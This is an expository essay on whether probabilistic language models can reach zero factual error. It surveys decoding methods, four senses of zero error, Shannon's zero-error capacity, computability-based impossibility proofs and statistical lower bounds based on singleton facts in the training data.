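# Can probabilistic generative models reach zero factual error?

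## What zero error means for a generative model

A generative model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and produces one of them, usually by a random draw. The most familiar examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their answers sometimes contain false statements that read as fluently as the rest. Engineers have several ways to make these errors rarer. Whether the rate can reach zero is a harder question, partly because "zero error" has at least four meanings, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

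### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write as

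p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". With a prompt, every factor is conditional on the prompt too. So the prompt fixes a probability distribution over all possible answers, true and false alike, and the user sees a single draw from it.

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. For example, given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne (these numbers are invented). Plain sampling would then produce Sydney about 8 times in 100. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would produce Canberra every time. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before sampling by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. T = 1 leaves them unchanged, T = 0.5 raises Canberra to 99%, and T = 2 lowers it to 69%.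 As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Two other methods exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. None of these methods changes what the model has learned, a point that *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) makes about temperature.

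### Randomness and error

In the Australian example, sampling causes the errors, since the model ranks the truth first and sampling sometimes picks another answer. But when the model ranks a falsehood first, reducing the randomness can make errors more frequent. Suppose the model has absorbed a common misconception and gives Sydney a probability of 60% and Canberra 40%. Sampling is then wrong 60% of the time, sampling at T = 0.5 is wrong 69% of the time, and greedy decoding is always wrong.

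A model can also produce random outputs without making errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, describes a trivial model that outputs a randomly chosen text from its training data. If those texts contain no errors, neither do the model's outputs. Nobody would want such a model, but it proves that random output can be free of error. A model's error rate is the total probability it assigns to false outputs, so a model that spreads its probability over millions of outputs has zero error if all of them are true.

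Language models normally compute their probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so under plain sampling every false sentence has some chance of appearing. Greedy, top-k and top-p decoding set many of those chances to exactly zero, but because they select tokens by probability, they can still produce a likely falsehood.

Random sampling lowers accuracy much more in some models than in others. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared thirteen models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3. Six lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy over that range, and the other seven lost at most 10. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covered 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware, and temperature zero (greedy decoding) gave the most correct answers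 in only 60% of them. The choice of temperature rarely changed a model's overall score by more than 3 points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. Greedy decoding can also compound errors, according to the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), because an early wrong token becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything after it.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that some errors are not due to chance. For each question, the researchers took the greedy answer and 15 random samples, and they called an error "self-consistent" when all sixteen answers gave the same wrong content. They tested Qwen and Llama models of very different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). As the models grew, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer, while self-consistent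 errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. These models are old by now and the frequencies have surely changed, but engineers make the same distinction about any machine, between random failures, which vary from one trial to the next, and systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do.

Commercial services still return different texts for the same prompt at temperature zero, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte summarise the company's experiment, in which 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero gave 80 different texts. The differences come from rounding, because a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. *Understanding and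 Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips also matter. Once Thinking Machines had fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 texts were identical. This makes a model's output reproducible but does not correct its mistakes.

### Errors, abstentions and calibration

A factual error is a false statement that a system presents as true, whatever the cause. A hallucination is a plausible factual error produced by a model; OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines the word in nearly the same way. Some researchers use it differently, for output that has no basis in the prompt or the training data. On that definition a summary that adds a true fact missing from the original document hallucinates without making a factual error. (Whether a reader can check a statement is a separate matter from both.)

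Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and coverage is the share of questions a system answers. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of them, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Coverage was thus 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers all questions or only those answered. The newer model was wrong on 26% of all questions but on 54% of those it answered. For o4-mini, the two rates were 75% and 76%.

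A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the corresponding outputs are right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Likewise, a calibrated model that gives its answers a 70% chance of being right will be wrong on three in ten of them. Calibration doesn't prevent those errors, but it does help users judge which answers to doubt.

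### Four meanings of zero error

The most demanding meaning is *universal zero*, meaning no error on any possible input. The number of possible prompts is unlimited, so testing alone cannot establish it, and theorists have proved that under certain assumptions no computable model attains it. Those assumptions matter, because universal zero is easy to reach if the system may abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator to answer a fixed list of questions and well-formed sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It makes no errors, provided the database is correct and an abstention does not count as an error. A program that always abstains does equally well. Anyone who claims universal zero therefore has to state what the system must answer.

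*Finite-set zero* means no error on a specified, finite list of inputs, so every input can be checked. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, calls the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes its "zero-error horizon". With a fixed prompt, greedy decoding and no calculator, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, correctly multiplied all 15,876 pairs of whole numbers up to 126. It then answered 10314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10414. The horizon holds only for the exact conditions of the check. One small Qwen model made no mistakes up to 15 with one prompt, but failed at 13 with a prompt that began by telling it that it was a calculator.

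*Vanishing error* means that for any positive error level, however small, it is possible to build a system whose probability of error is below it. That probability depends on the operational profile, which is the distribution of requests and conditions that a system meets in actual use. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it for deterministic models as the chance that an input drawn from such a distribution receives an unacceptable output. The paper also shows why vanishing error can coexist with a failure of universal zero. Suppose all possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and question i arrives with probability (1/2)ⁱ. A system that is wrong on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that one of them arrives is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. That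 figure no longer holds if users start asking different questions.

*Observed zero*, the weakest sense, means that no error occurred in a particular trial, which can happen even with a model that makes errors. The largest Qwen model in Sato's study got 141 of the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 wrong, an error rate of 1.4%. A tester who picked 100 of those products at random would still have about a 23% chance of seeing no mistakes.

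### Shannon's noisy channel

The gap between exactly zero and as close to zero as anyone likes is much older than language models. Claude Shannon, in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956), worked it out for communication lines. Consider a line that carries bits, zeros and ones, and flips each bit independently with probability p, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is not one half. (At one half the output is pure noise.)

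Let p be 10%. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the chance of getting a bit wrong falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five repetitions it is about 0.9%, and enough repetitions bring it below any chosen level above zero. Repetition is slow, but more efficient codes avoid most of the slowdown. Shannon defines the ordinary capacity of a channel as the highest rate at which messages can pass while the probability of error approaches zero. For this line, it is about 0.53 bits of message per bit sent.

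The sender cannot get the probability of error to exactly zero at any speed. Whatever two codewords the sender uses, noise can turn both into the same received string, and the receiver then has to guess. By Shannon's bound, a code with M codewords of length n has an error probability of at least ((M − 1)/M) × qⁿ, where q is the smallest nonzero probability with which any letter arrives as any other or as itself. For the 10% line, q is 0.1. With two codewords of a hundred bits, the bound is half of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is above zero but too small for anyone ever to observe.

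Not every noisy channel is like this. Shannon also considers one with five letters, 0 to 4, arranged in a ring so that the receiver can confuse each letter only with its two neighbours. A sender who uses only 0 and 2 will never be misunderstood. Sending those letters in pairs gives four safe messages, but Shannon found a set of five: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. Any two of these have letters in at least one position that the receiver cannot confuse. Whether zero error is possible depends on which confusions have a probability of exactly zero, not on how small the other probabilities are.

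Plain sampling from a softmax resembles the bit-flipping line only in that every output, including a false one, has some probability. A system that blocks certain outputs altogether is more like the ring. The comparison ends there, because Shannon's sender has the true message and can add redundancy to protect it, whereas a language model may never have had the true answer, and a code cannot supply it.

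### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Kalai and colleagues count an output with one or more falsehoods as a single error. This convention is sensible, but it makes long answers look much worse than short ones from the same model. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with 50 claims then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of being entirely correct, and an answer with 200 claims has about a 13% chance. If the chance of error per claim is 0.1%, these figures rise to about 95% and 82%.

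The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for language models. Sato notes that an incorrect output often damages the model's later reasoning, so errors tend to cluster. With an error rate of 1% per claim and 50 claims per answer, the share of wholly correct answers could be anywhere from 50%, if each flawed answer contained only one false claim, to 99%, if every claim in a flawed answer were false. It would be about 60% if errors were independent. At 0.1% per claim, the range narrows to between 95% and 99.9%. Clustering then hardly changes how many answers are flawed, though it can determine whether a flawed answer contains a single wrong date or fifty claims that all rest on the same false premise.

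## Proofs that every computable model makes some errors

The best-known arguments that error is unavoidable come from the theory of computation and concern universal zero. They treat a language model as a *computable function*, which here means a program that accepts any finite text, always finishes, and always gives the same output for the same input. Greedy decoding and sampling with a fixed random seed both fit this description. The proofs assume nothing else about the model, so they apply to any program that meets this definition.

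### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a "formal world" in which a ground truth function f gives every input s exactly one correct output, f(s). A model learns from a growing stream of correct input-output pairs, and it hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f(s) for at least one input s. They ask whether any training procedure can avoid hallucination for every possible f.

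The proof that every computable model makes some errors uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be a list of the models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be a list of all possible inputs. For each input sᵢ, let the true output be one that none of the first i models gives for that input. Such an output always exists because those models give at most i different outputs for sᵢ, and there are infinitely many strings.

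In the invented example below, the outputs are whole numbers and the truth is always the smallest number that the rule allows.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| h₃ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h₄ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At s₃, for example, the first three models answer 1, 0 and 2, so the truth is 3. Model h₄ happens to be right at s₂ and s₃, but from s₄ onwards the rule excludes its answer. In general, model hₖ is wrong on sₖ and every later input, so every model in the list makes infinitely many errors. Retraining doesn't help, because the retrained model is already in the list.

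### What the argument assumes about the truth

This proof defines the truth using the models' own answers. It shows that there is a possible truth on which all the listed models fail, but not that the actual truth about capital cities or drug doses is such a truth. A calculator that adds correctly would also fail if someone defined the "correct" sums to differ from its answers, but its answers would still be right in ordinary arithmetic.

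Some papers omit this condition. Xu and colleagues themselves argue that hallucination must also be inevitable in the real world because the formal world is part of it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal proof and concludes that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible". The proof supports only the weaker claim that no model is free of error under every conceivable ground truth.

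Whether the truth f is computable depends on which models are in the list. Xu and colleagues use lists that a program can generate, such as one containing every model that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). For such a list, f is computable, because a program can run the first i models on sᵢ and pick an answer that none of them gave. That program makes no errors in that world, but it isn't in the list. Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the result by listing all computable models at once. Every model then makes errors on the same truth, but no program can compute that truth, because such a program would be in the list and its output would have to differ from itself. This version also covers a model bundled with a calculator and a fixed database, since the bundle is a computable function too. Xu and colleagues had exempted models with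 outside sources of knowledge from their theorem.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, who is not the Xu of the diagonal proof, accepts the theorem but raises three objections to its relevance. One is that the world it describes is adversarial, like a tester who asks for 1 + 1, rejects 2 in favour of 3, retrains the model and then insists on 4. Another is that real prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many and a large enough training set could contain them all. This is true but of little practical help, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

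The remaining objection, that a question can have more than one acceptable answer, seems to me the most damaging. Xu and colleagues' definition counts both "I don't know" and an unfinished answer as hallucinations because they differ from f. One of their examples of a hallucination-prone task is listing all 2ⁿ strings of length n in a two-letter alphabet, which no polynomial-time model can finish when n is large. A model that fails to finish the list need not state anything false.

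### Questions that no program can settle

A second family of proofs uses questions whose answers don't depend on the model being tested. In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) draw on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

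*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) shows that a computable model forced to answer whether any given program halts makes infinitely many errors. If the model were wrong about only finitely many programs, an engineer could store the right answers for those programs in a table and use the model for all the others. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

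The halting argument is better than the diagonal one for showing universal error, because the truth is the same for all models and doesn't depend on their answers. But it requires the system to answer "halts" or "runs forever" every time. An undecidable question doesn't force a system to say something false. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. A system asked about the hypothesis can acceptably answer that it is undecidable from those axioms.

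Banerjee and colleagues go further and claim that every stage of a model's operation, from compiling training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. Undecidability alone cannot support this claim. It means that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts, but it implies nothing about the chance of error on a particular question. Many programs obviously halt, and a model can be right about all of those.

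### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept that there are infinitely many errors but deny that this matters in practice, because infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability, as in the earlier example of a system that fails only after the twentieth question. The diagonal table allows this, since model h₂₁ is certain to be wrong from s₂₁ onwards but need not be wrong earlier. A list of all computable models includes one that has memorised the first twenty answers and another that has memorised the first thousand.

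Their main theorem turns this observation into a statement about training. There is a training method that brings the probability of error below any chosen level above zero, whatever the truth and whatever the distribution of questions, on these conditions:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable. (The proof can tolerate some bad answers if the most frequent answer to each question is a good one.)
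- There are enough examples.

To know in advance how many examples are enough, the trainer also needs a bound on how often long prompts occur. Without one, training will still eventually succeed as examples are added, but for any number of examples fixed in advance, some combination of correct answers and prompt distribution leaves the expected error rate at one half or more.

The proof uses rote memorisation. The program stores every question in a sample with its answer, looks up each new question, and returns an empty string if the question isn't stored. This works because there are only finitely many short prompts, and a large enough sample will include nearly all the ones people are at all likely to ask.

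The difficulty is the number of examples needed. The proof uses about (2K/ε) × ln(K/ε) examples, where ε is the tolerated error, K is the alphabet size raised to the power n + 1, and n is the length beyond which prompts are rare. For an alphabet of 27 characters, with at most 0.5% of prompts longer than 20 characters, the formula gives roughly 2 × 10³⁴ examples for an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that the requirement grows exponentially for any method that assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the truth. They stress that real models don't need this much data, because real language has a lot of structure they can use. They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not computability.

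I think the reply succeeds against the diagonal argument but achieves little else. The positive theorem is as remote from practice as the negative one. It needs a supply of correct answers that may not exist, and when no program can compute the correct answers, no program can produce them for training either. Suzuki and colleagues also grant that whether a tiny probability of error is acceptable depends on the application.

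Error rates can stay high under other assumptions. In the theory of "generation in the limit", an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new valid strings. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the algorithm infinitely many errors and limits only their rate, but shows that for some collections of possible languages, no algorithm can guarantee any rate below 100%. The rote memoriser works because it gets a supply of questions with correct answers, which the algorithm in this setting doesn't get.

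### How much coverage survives abstention

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that if a model answers a question outside its training data, a diagonal construction can produce a formal world in which that answer is wrong. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) more usefully asks how many questions a system can answer without making any errors.

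In this setting, a system may output Yes, No or Abstain, and only a wrong Yes or No counts as a hallucination. If A is a set of questions whose answer is Yes, B is a set whose answer is No, and a computable system answers all of them correctly, then the questions to which it says Yes form a set that contains all of A and none of B, and a program can decide what belongs to that set. Logicians have proved that no such set exists for some pairs of non-overlapping sets, which are called *computably inseparable*. No computable system can answer every question in such a pair correctly, even if it may abstain on all other questions.

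In arithmetic, for example, let A be the sentences that a standard set of axioms can prove, and B the sentences that it can refute. A program can search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, and it will find one if either exists. If neither exists, the search never ends. To abstain on such sentences, the program has to stop searching at some point, and it will then also abstain on some sentences whose proofs are merely long.

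This loss of coverage is real, but it may be small. Imamura's theorem is a worst-case result and does not quantify the loss. The reasoning of Suzuki and colleagues also applies to coverage. For any fixed distribution of sentences, a long enough search settles all but a tiny share, by probability, of those that have a proof or a refutation. A system that answers only the questions its search settles makes no errors, and its coverage of the answerable questions can come as close to 100% as desired. However, no general rule can compute how long the search must run.

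The obstacle disappears in some areas of mathematics. Imamura mentions Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. A program can decide every sentence in it. But Xu and colleagues also list it as prone to hallucination, because the time needed to decide a sentence grows doubly exponentially with the sentence's length. A system with a realistic time limit would have to abstain on some sentences there too.

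### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu thinks that the diagonal proofs reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Xu begins by distinguishing three kinds of error. If a model gives Chang'an as the capital of China, which it was centuries ago, its knowledge is outdated, and Xu doesn't call this a hallucination. If it contradicts a fact in its training data, it has a false memory, which further training can correct. Xu considers only false generalisations inevitable. These occur when past experience supports several conclusions and the model draws a wrong one.

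The reason is the problem of induction. Bertrand Russell's turkey is fed at the same hour every day and concludes that it always will be, but one day it is slaughtered instead. Xu agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that errors can become rare in a "closed world", where future questions resemble the training data. But in an "open world", where time is unlimited and nobody has specified the tasks in advance, no amount of past data guarantees that the next answer will be correct. A second model trained to detect errors has the same weakness, because it must also generalise.

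This is a fair criticism of the vanishing-error theorem, whose guarantee depends on the distribution staying the same. But it doesn't show that errors are "inevitable", because an answer can still be correct when past data doesn't guarantee it. The classification doesn't reduce the number of factual errors either, since a user who reads that Chang'an is the capital has been misinformed whatever the cause.

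Bowen Xu rejects abstention as a way to avoid errors, arguing that nobody wants a machine that only repeats what it has memorised. Xu's example is a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, and should be able to work out 1 × 2. But that answer follows logically from the two facts, so a program can derive it without risking a false generalisation. The argument is much stronger for questions about the world, where the answer doesn't follow from anything the system knows.

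### Karpowicz's auction

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model instead of at its inputs and outputs. The paper pictures the model's components as bidders in an auction. Each holds some knowledge, reports it, and receives a credit or a charge for its influence on the answer. Karpowicz asks for four properties at once:

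- Each component does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report.
- The credits and charges add up to zero, which stands for adding no confidence beyond what the components supplied.
- No component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

The theorem is that these cannot all hold when the components contest a fact, which roughly means that they all hold it and each one's report changes the value of the others' reports. The proof relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which fixes the form of the payments in any truthful and efficient auction. It leaves open only a side payment to each bidder that doesn't depend on that bidder's own report. For the account to balance, the side payments must add up to a total determined by all the reports together.

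A simplified case with two bidders shows why this can fail. Suppose both know the same fact, and the required total is 1 if at least one of them reports it and 0 if neither does. When neither has reported, a report by either bidder must raise the side payments by 1. Since each payment depends only on the other bidder's report, two reports raise the payments by 2, but the required total is still 1. If the bidders know different facts worth 1 each and both report, the required total is 2 and the payments match it.

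The result depends on several assumptions, which Karpowicz states openly. It no longer holds if honesty only has to be the best policy on average, because economists have known since the 1970s how to make the account balance in that case. It also doesn't hold if some available answer can express the whole relevant truth. And with more than two components, it requires a fact common to all of them, not just facts shared by each pair.

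In this paper, "hallucination" means excess confidence, and Karpowicz states that the theorem doesn't prove any output false. A second theorem in the paper shows how excess confidence differs from factual error. Suppose two components assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to the correct next word, and the model averages them to 50%. A standard penalty for forecasts is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The components' average penalty is 1.20, and the averaged forecast's penalty is 0.69. Karpowicz counts the gap of 0.51 as confidence created by the averaging, even though the word is correct. In the version for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, redrawing the boundaries between components changes the gap but not the output. So the theorem may help to analyse how a model combines its knowledge, but it sets no lower limit on factual error.

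### Which zero each result concerns

| Result | Meaning of zero error |
|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | Rules out universal zero under a truth constructed against the models, with abstention counted as an error |
| Halting problem (Banerjee and colleagues) | Rules out universal zero for a system that must always answer yes or no |
| Rote memorisation (Suzuki and colleagues) | Permits vanishing error, given enough correct data from an unchanging operational profile |
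| Computable inseparability (Imamura) | Permits universal zero with abstention, but not with full coverage of certain sets of questions |
| Open world (Bowen Xu) | Removes the guarantee of vanishing error when the operational profile changes |
| Auction (Karpowicz) | None of the four, since it concerns confidence and not truth |

None of these results rules out zero error on a finite set of questions. If every question on a finite list has a correct answer, a table of those answers is a computable model that makes no errors on the list, even if every question is about whether some program halts. Someone still has to find the answers, and computability theory provides no general method for doing so.

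## Errors caused by information the model never had

Language models often lack the information needed to answer a question. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Answering takes little computation, since any program could store the date in a few bytes, but the training data most likely mentioned his birthday rarely or not at all.

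*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) began the statistical study of such errors, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover prompts and abstentions. Unlike the diagonal argument, their theory gives a numerical lower limit on how often a certain kind of model errs after training on a given body of text. When that limit is above zero, the model's error rate cannot approach zero without more data or a different kind of training.

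### From judging answers to producing them

The theory is about pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which later training turns into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues show that even if the training text contains no falsehoods, a base model should still produce some.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution. The other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if it assigns the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The theorem relates the model's score on the test to its error rate when it generates text:

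error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises separately for each kind of mistake. If the model labels an error as valid, that error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as large. Now suppose the model labels some valid texts as invalid, and these texts make up 30% of the training distribution. They add 15% to the misclassification rate. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its own probability to texts below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold each have probability no higher than 1/|E|, so together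 they account for very little of that 30%, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

The theorem's lower bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. If a model knows nothing about a person and cannot abstain, it may give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid and misclassifies the half of the test items that are valid. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 99.73%, and the actual rate, 364/365, is the same to two decimal places.

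The reduction is useful because statisticians already know a good deal about why classifiers fail. They can fail because the data contain no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, or because the model is a poor fit for the task. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained all the information needed to get the correct answer, 1. Models process tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better model can remove errors of this kind, but it can't work out a birthday that is missing from its data.

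### Why pretraining leads to calibration

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. Training text usually gives birthdays and rarely contains "I don't know" in their place, so such a model differs greatly from the text and has a large δ. The bound therefore matters only if real base models have a small δ.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect δ to be small. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each training text. Suppose the texts above the threshold get 60% of the model's probability but make up 70% of the training distribution, so that δ is 10 percentage points. Multiplying the probabilities of those texts by about 1.56, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, would correct the mismatch and lower the loss. In general,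 δ equals the steepness of the loss with respect to this multiplier, measured where the multiplier is one. At a minimum of the loss, the steepness is zero, and so is δ. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with δ close to zero.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero but contains no factual information. A small δ also means calibration to the training text rather than to the model's own knowledge. A model that replaced every birthday it was unsure of with "I don't know" would have a large δ, even if those were exactly the birthdays it would have gotten wrong.

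The result therefore applies to calibrated base models, and Kalai and colleagues state this limit themselves. The question-and-answer database with a calculator, described earlier, makes no such errors because it says "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does. Post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, also pursues goals other than a low cross-entropy loss. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 show a well-calibrated model before reinforcement learning and a less well-calibrated one after it. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala, one of the team, said that nothing in principle prevents post-training from bringing hallucination down to zero. (In practice, common scoring methods reward guessing.)

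Giving up calibration doesn't by itself eliminate errors. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a person has a δ of 1 for that question.

### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the theorem for real data, a trainer needs to know how much is missing from the data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of examples in a sample that appear exactly once estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next example will be something new. This works because an example removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one to arrive, and it is new to the rest of the sample exactly when it had appeared only once.

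Kalai and colleagues use the term "singleton" for a question that the training data answer exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a small corpus mentions birthdays 100 times, with 20 people appearing once and eight people appearing ten times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 71% of the people (20 of 28) appear only once. About 20% of further mentions should then concern someone new.

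Their Arbitrary Facts theorem applies this to questions whose answers follow no pattern. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a fixed set independently of all the others, so that knowing a million birthdays does not help with the next. "I don't know" also counts as valid, and the training text may contain it. For N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

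where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays it is 364. The table works out the bound for a singleton rate of 20%.

| Training examples | Subtracted for 2/364 | Subtracted for chance in the sample | Lower limit on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 90.3 points | None |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
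| 100,000,000 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

With a hundred million examples, a calibrated model gets at least about 18% of answers wrong. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the singleton rate is a good estimate of the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. If δ is 18 points or more, the theorem no longer implies a minimum error rate above zero.

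With 10,000 examples, the result is uninformative even if nine in ten are singletons. This is because its allowance for chance is very large, not because small datasets are safe. Kalai and Vempala's original bound, which leaves out prompts and abstentions, subtracts only about 6 percentage points for chance at the same dataset size and confidence level.

In this theory, the errors come from people who never appeared in the training text. The singletons only indicate how often such people will come up, and a model may have memorised the singletons themselves perfectly. Adding honest examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because a base model learns to abstain where the writers did, and the writers had much information that the model lacks.

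The lower limit is consistent with the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues that errors can become as rare as desired. If the distribution of questions stays fixed, more data leaves fewer people unseen, and the limit falls towards zero. Both results also assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold.

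The capitals of countries appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is practically zero and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles should also include few singletons, because authors, publishers and other researchers repeat them, yet Kalai, in *When calibration goes awry*, calls them "a notorious source of hallucinations". Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear repeatedly, or on systematic ones such as sums. Errors in references must therefore have another cause, perhaps that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

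### Testing the theory on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new ones. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also grew.

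Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. In a more surprising experiment, they made the models miscalibrated on purpose. They showed the smaller T5 model a random 5% of the examples ten times each in the last third of training, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

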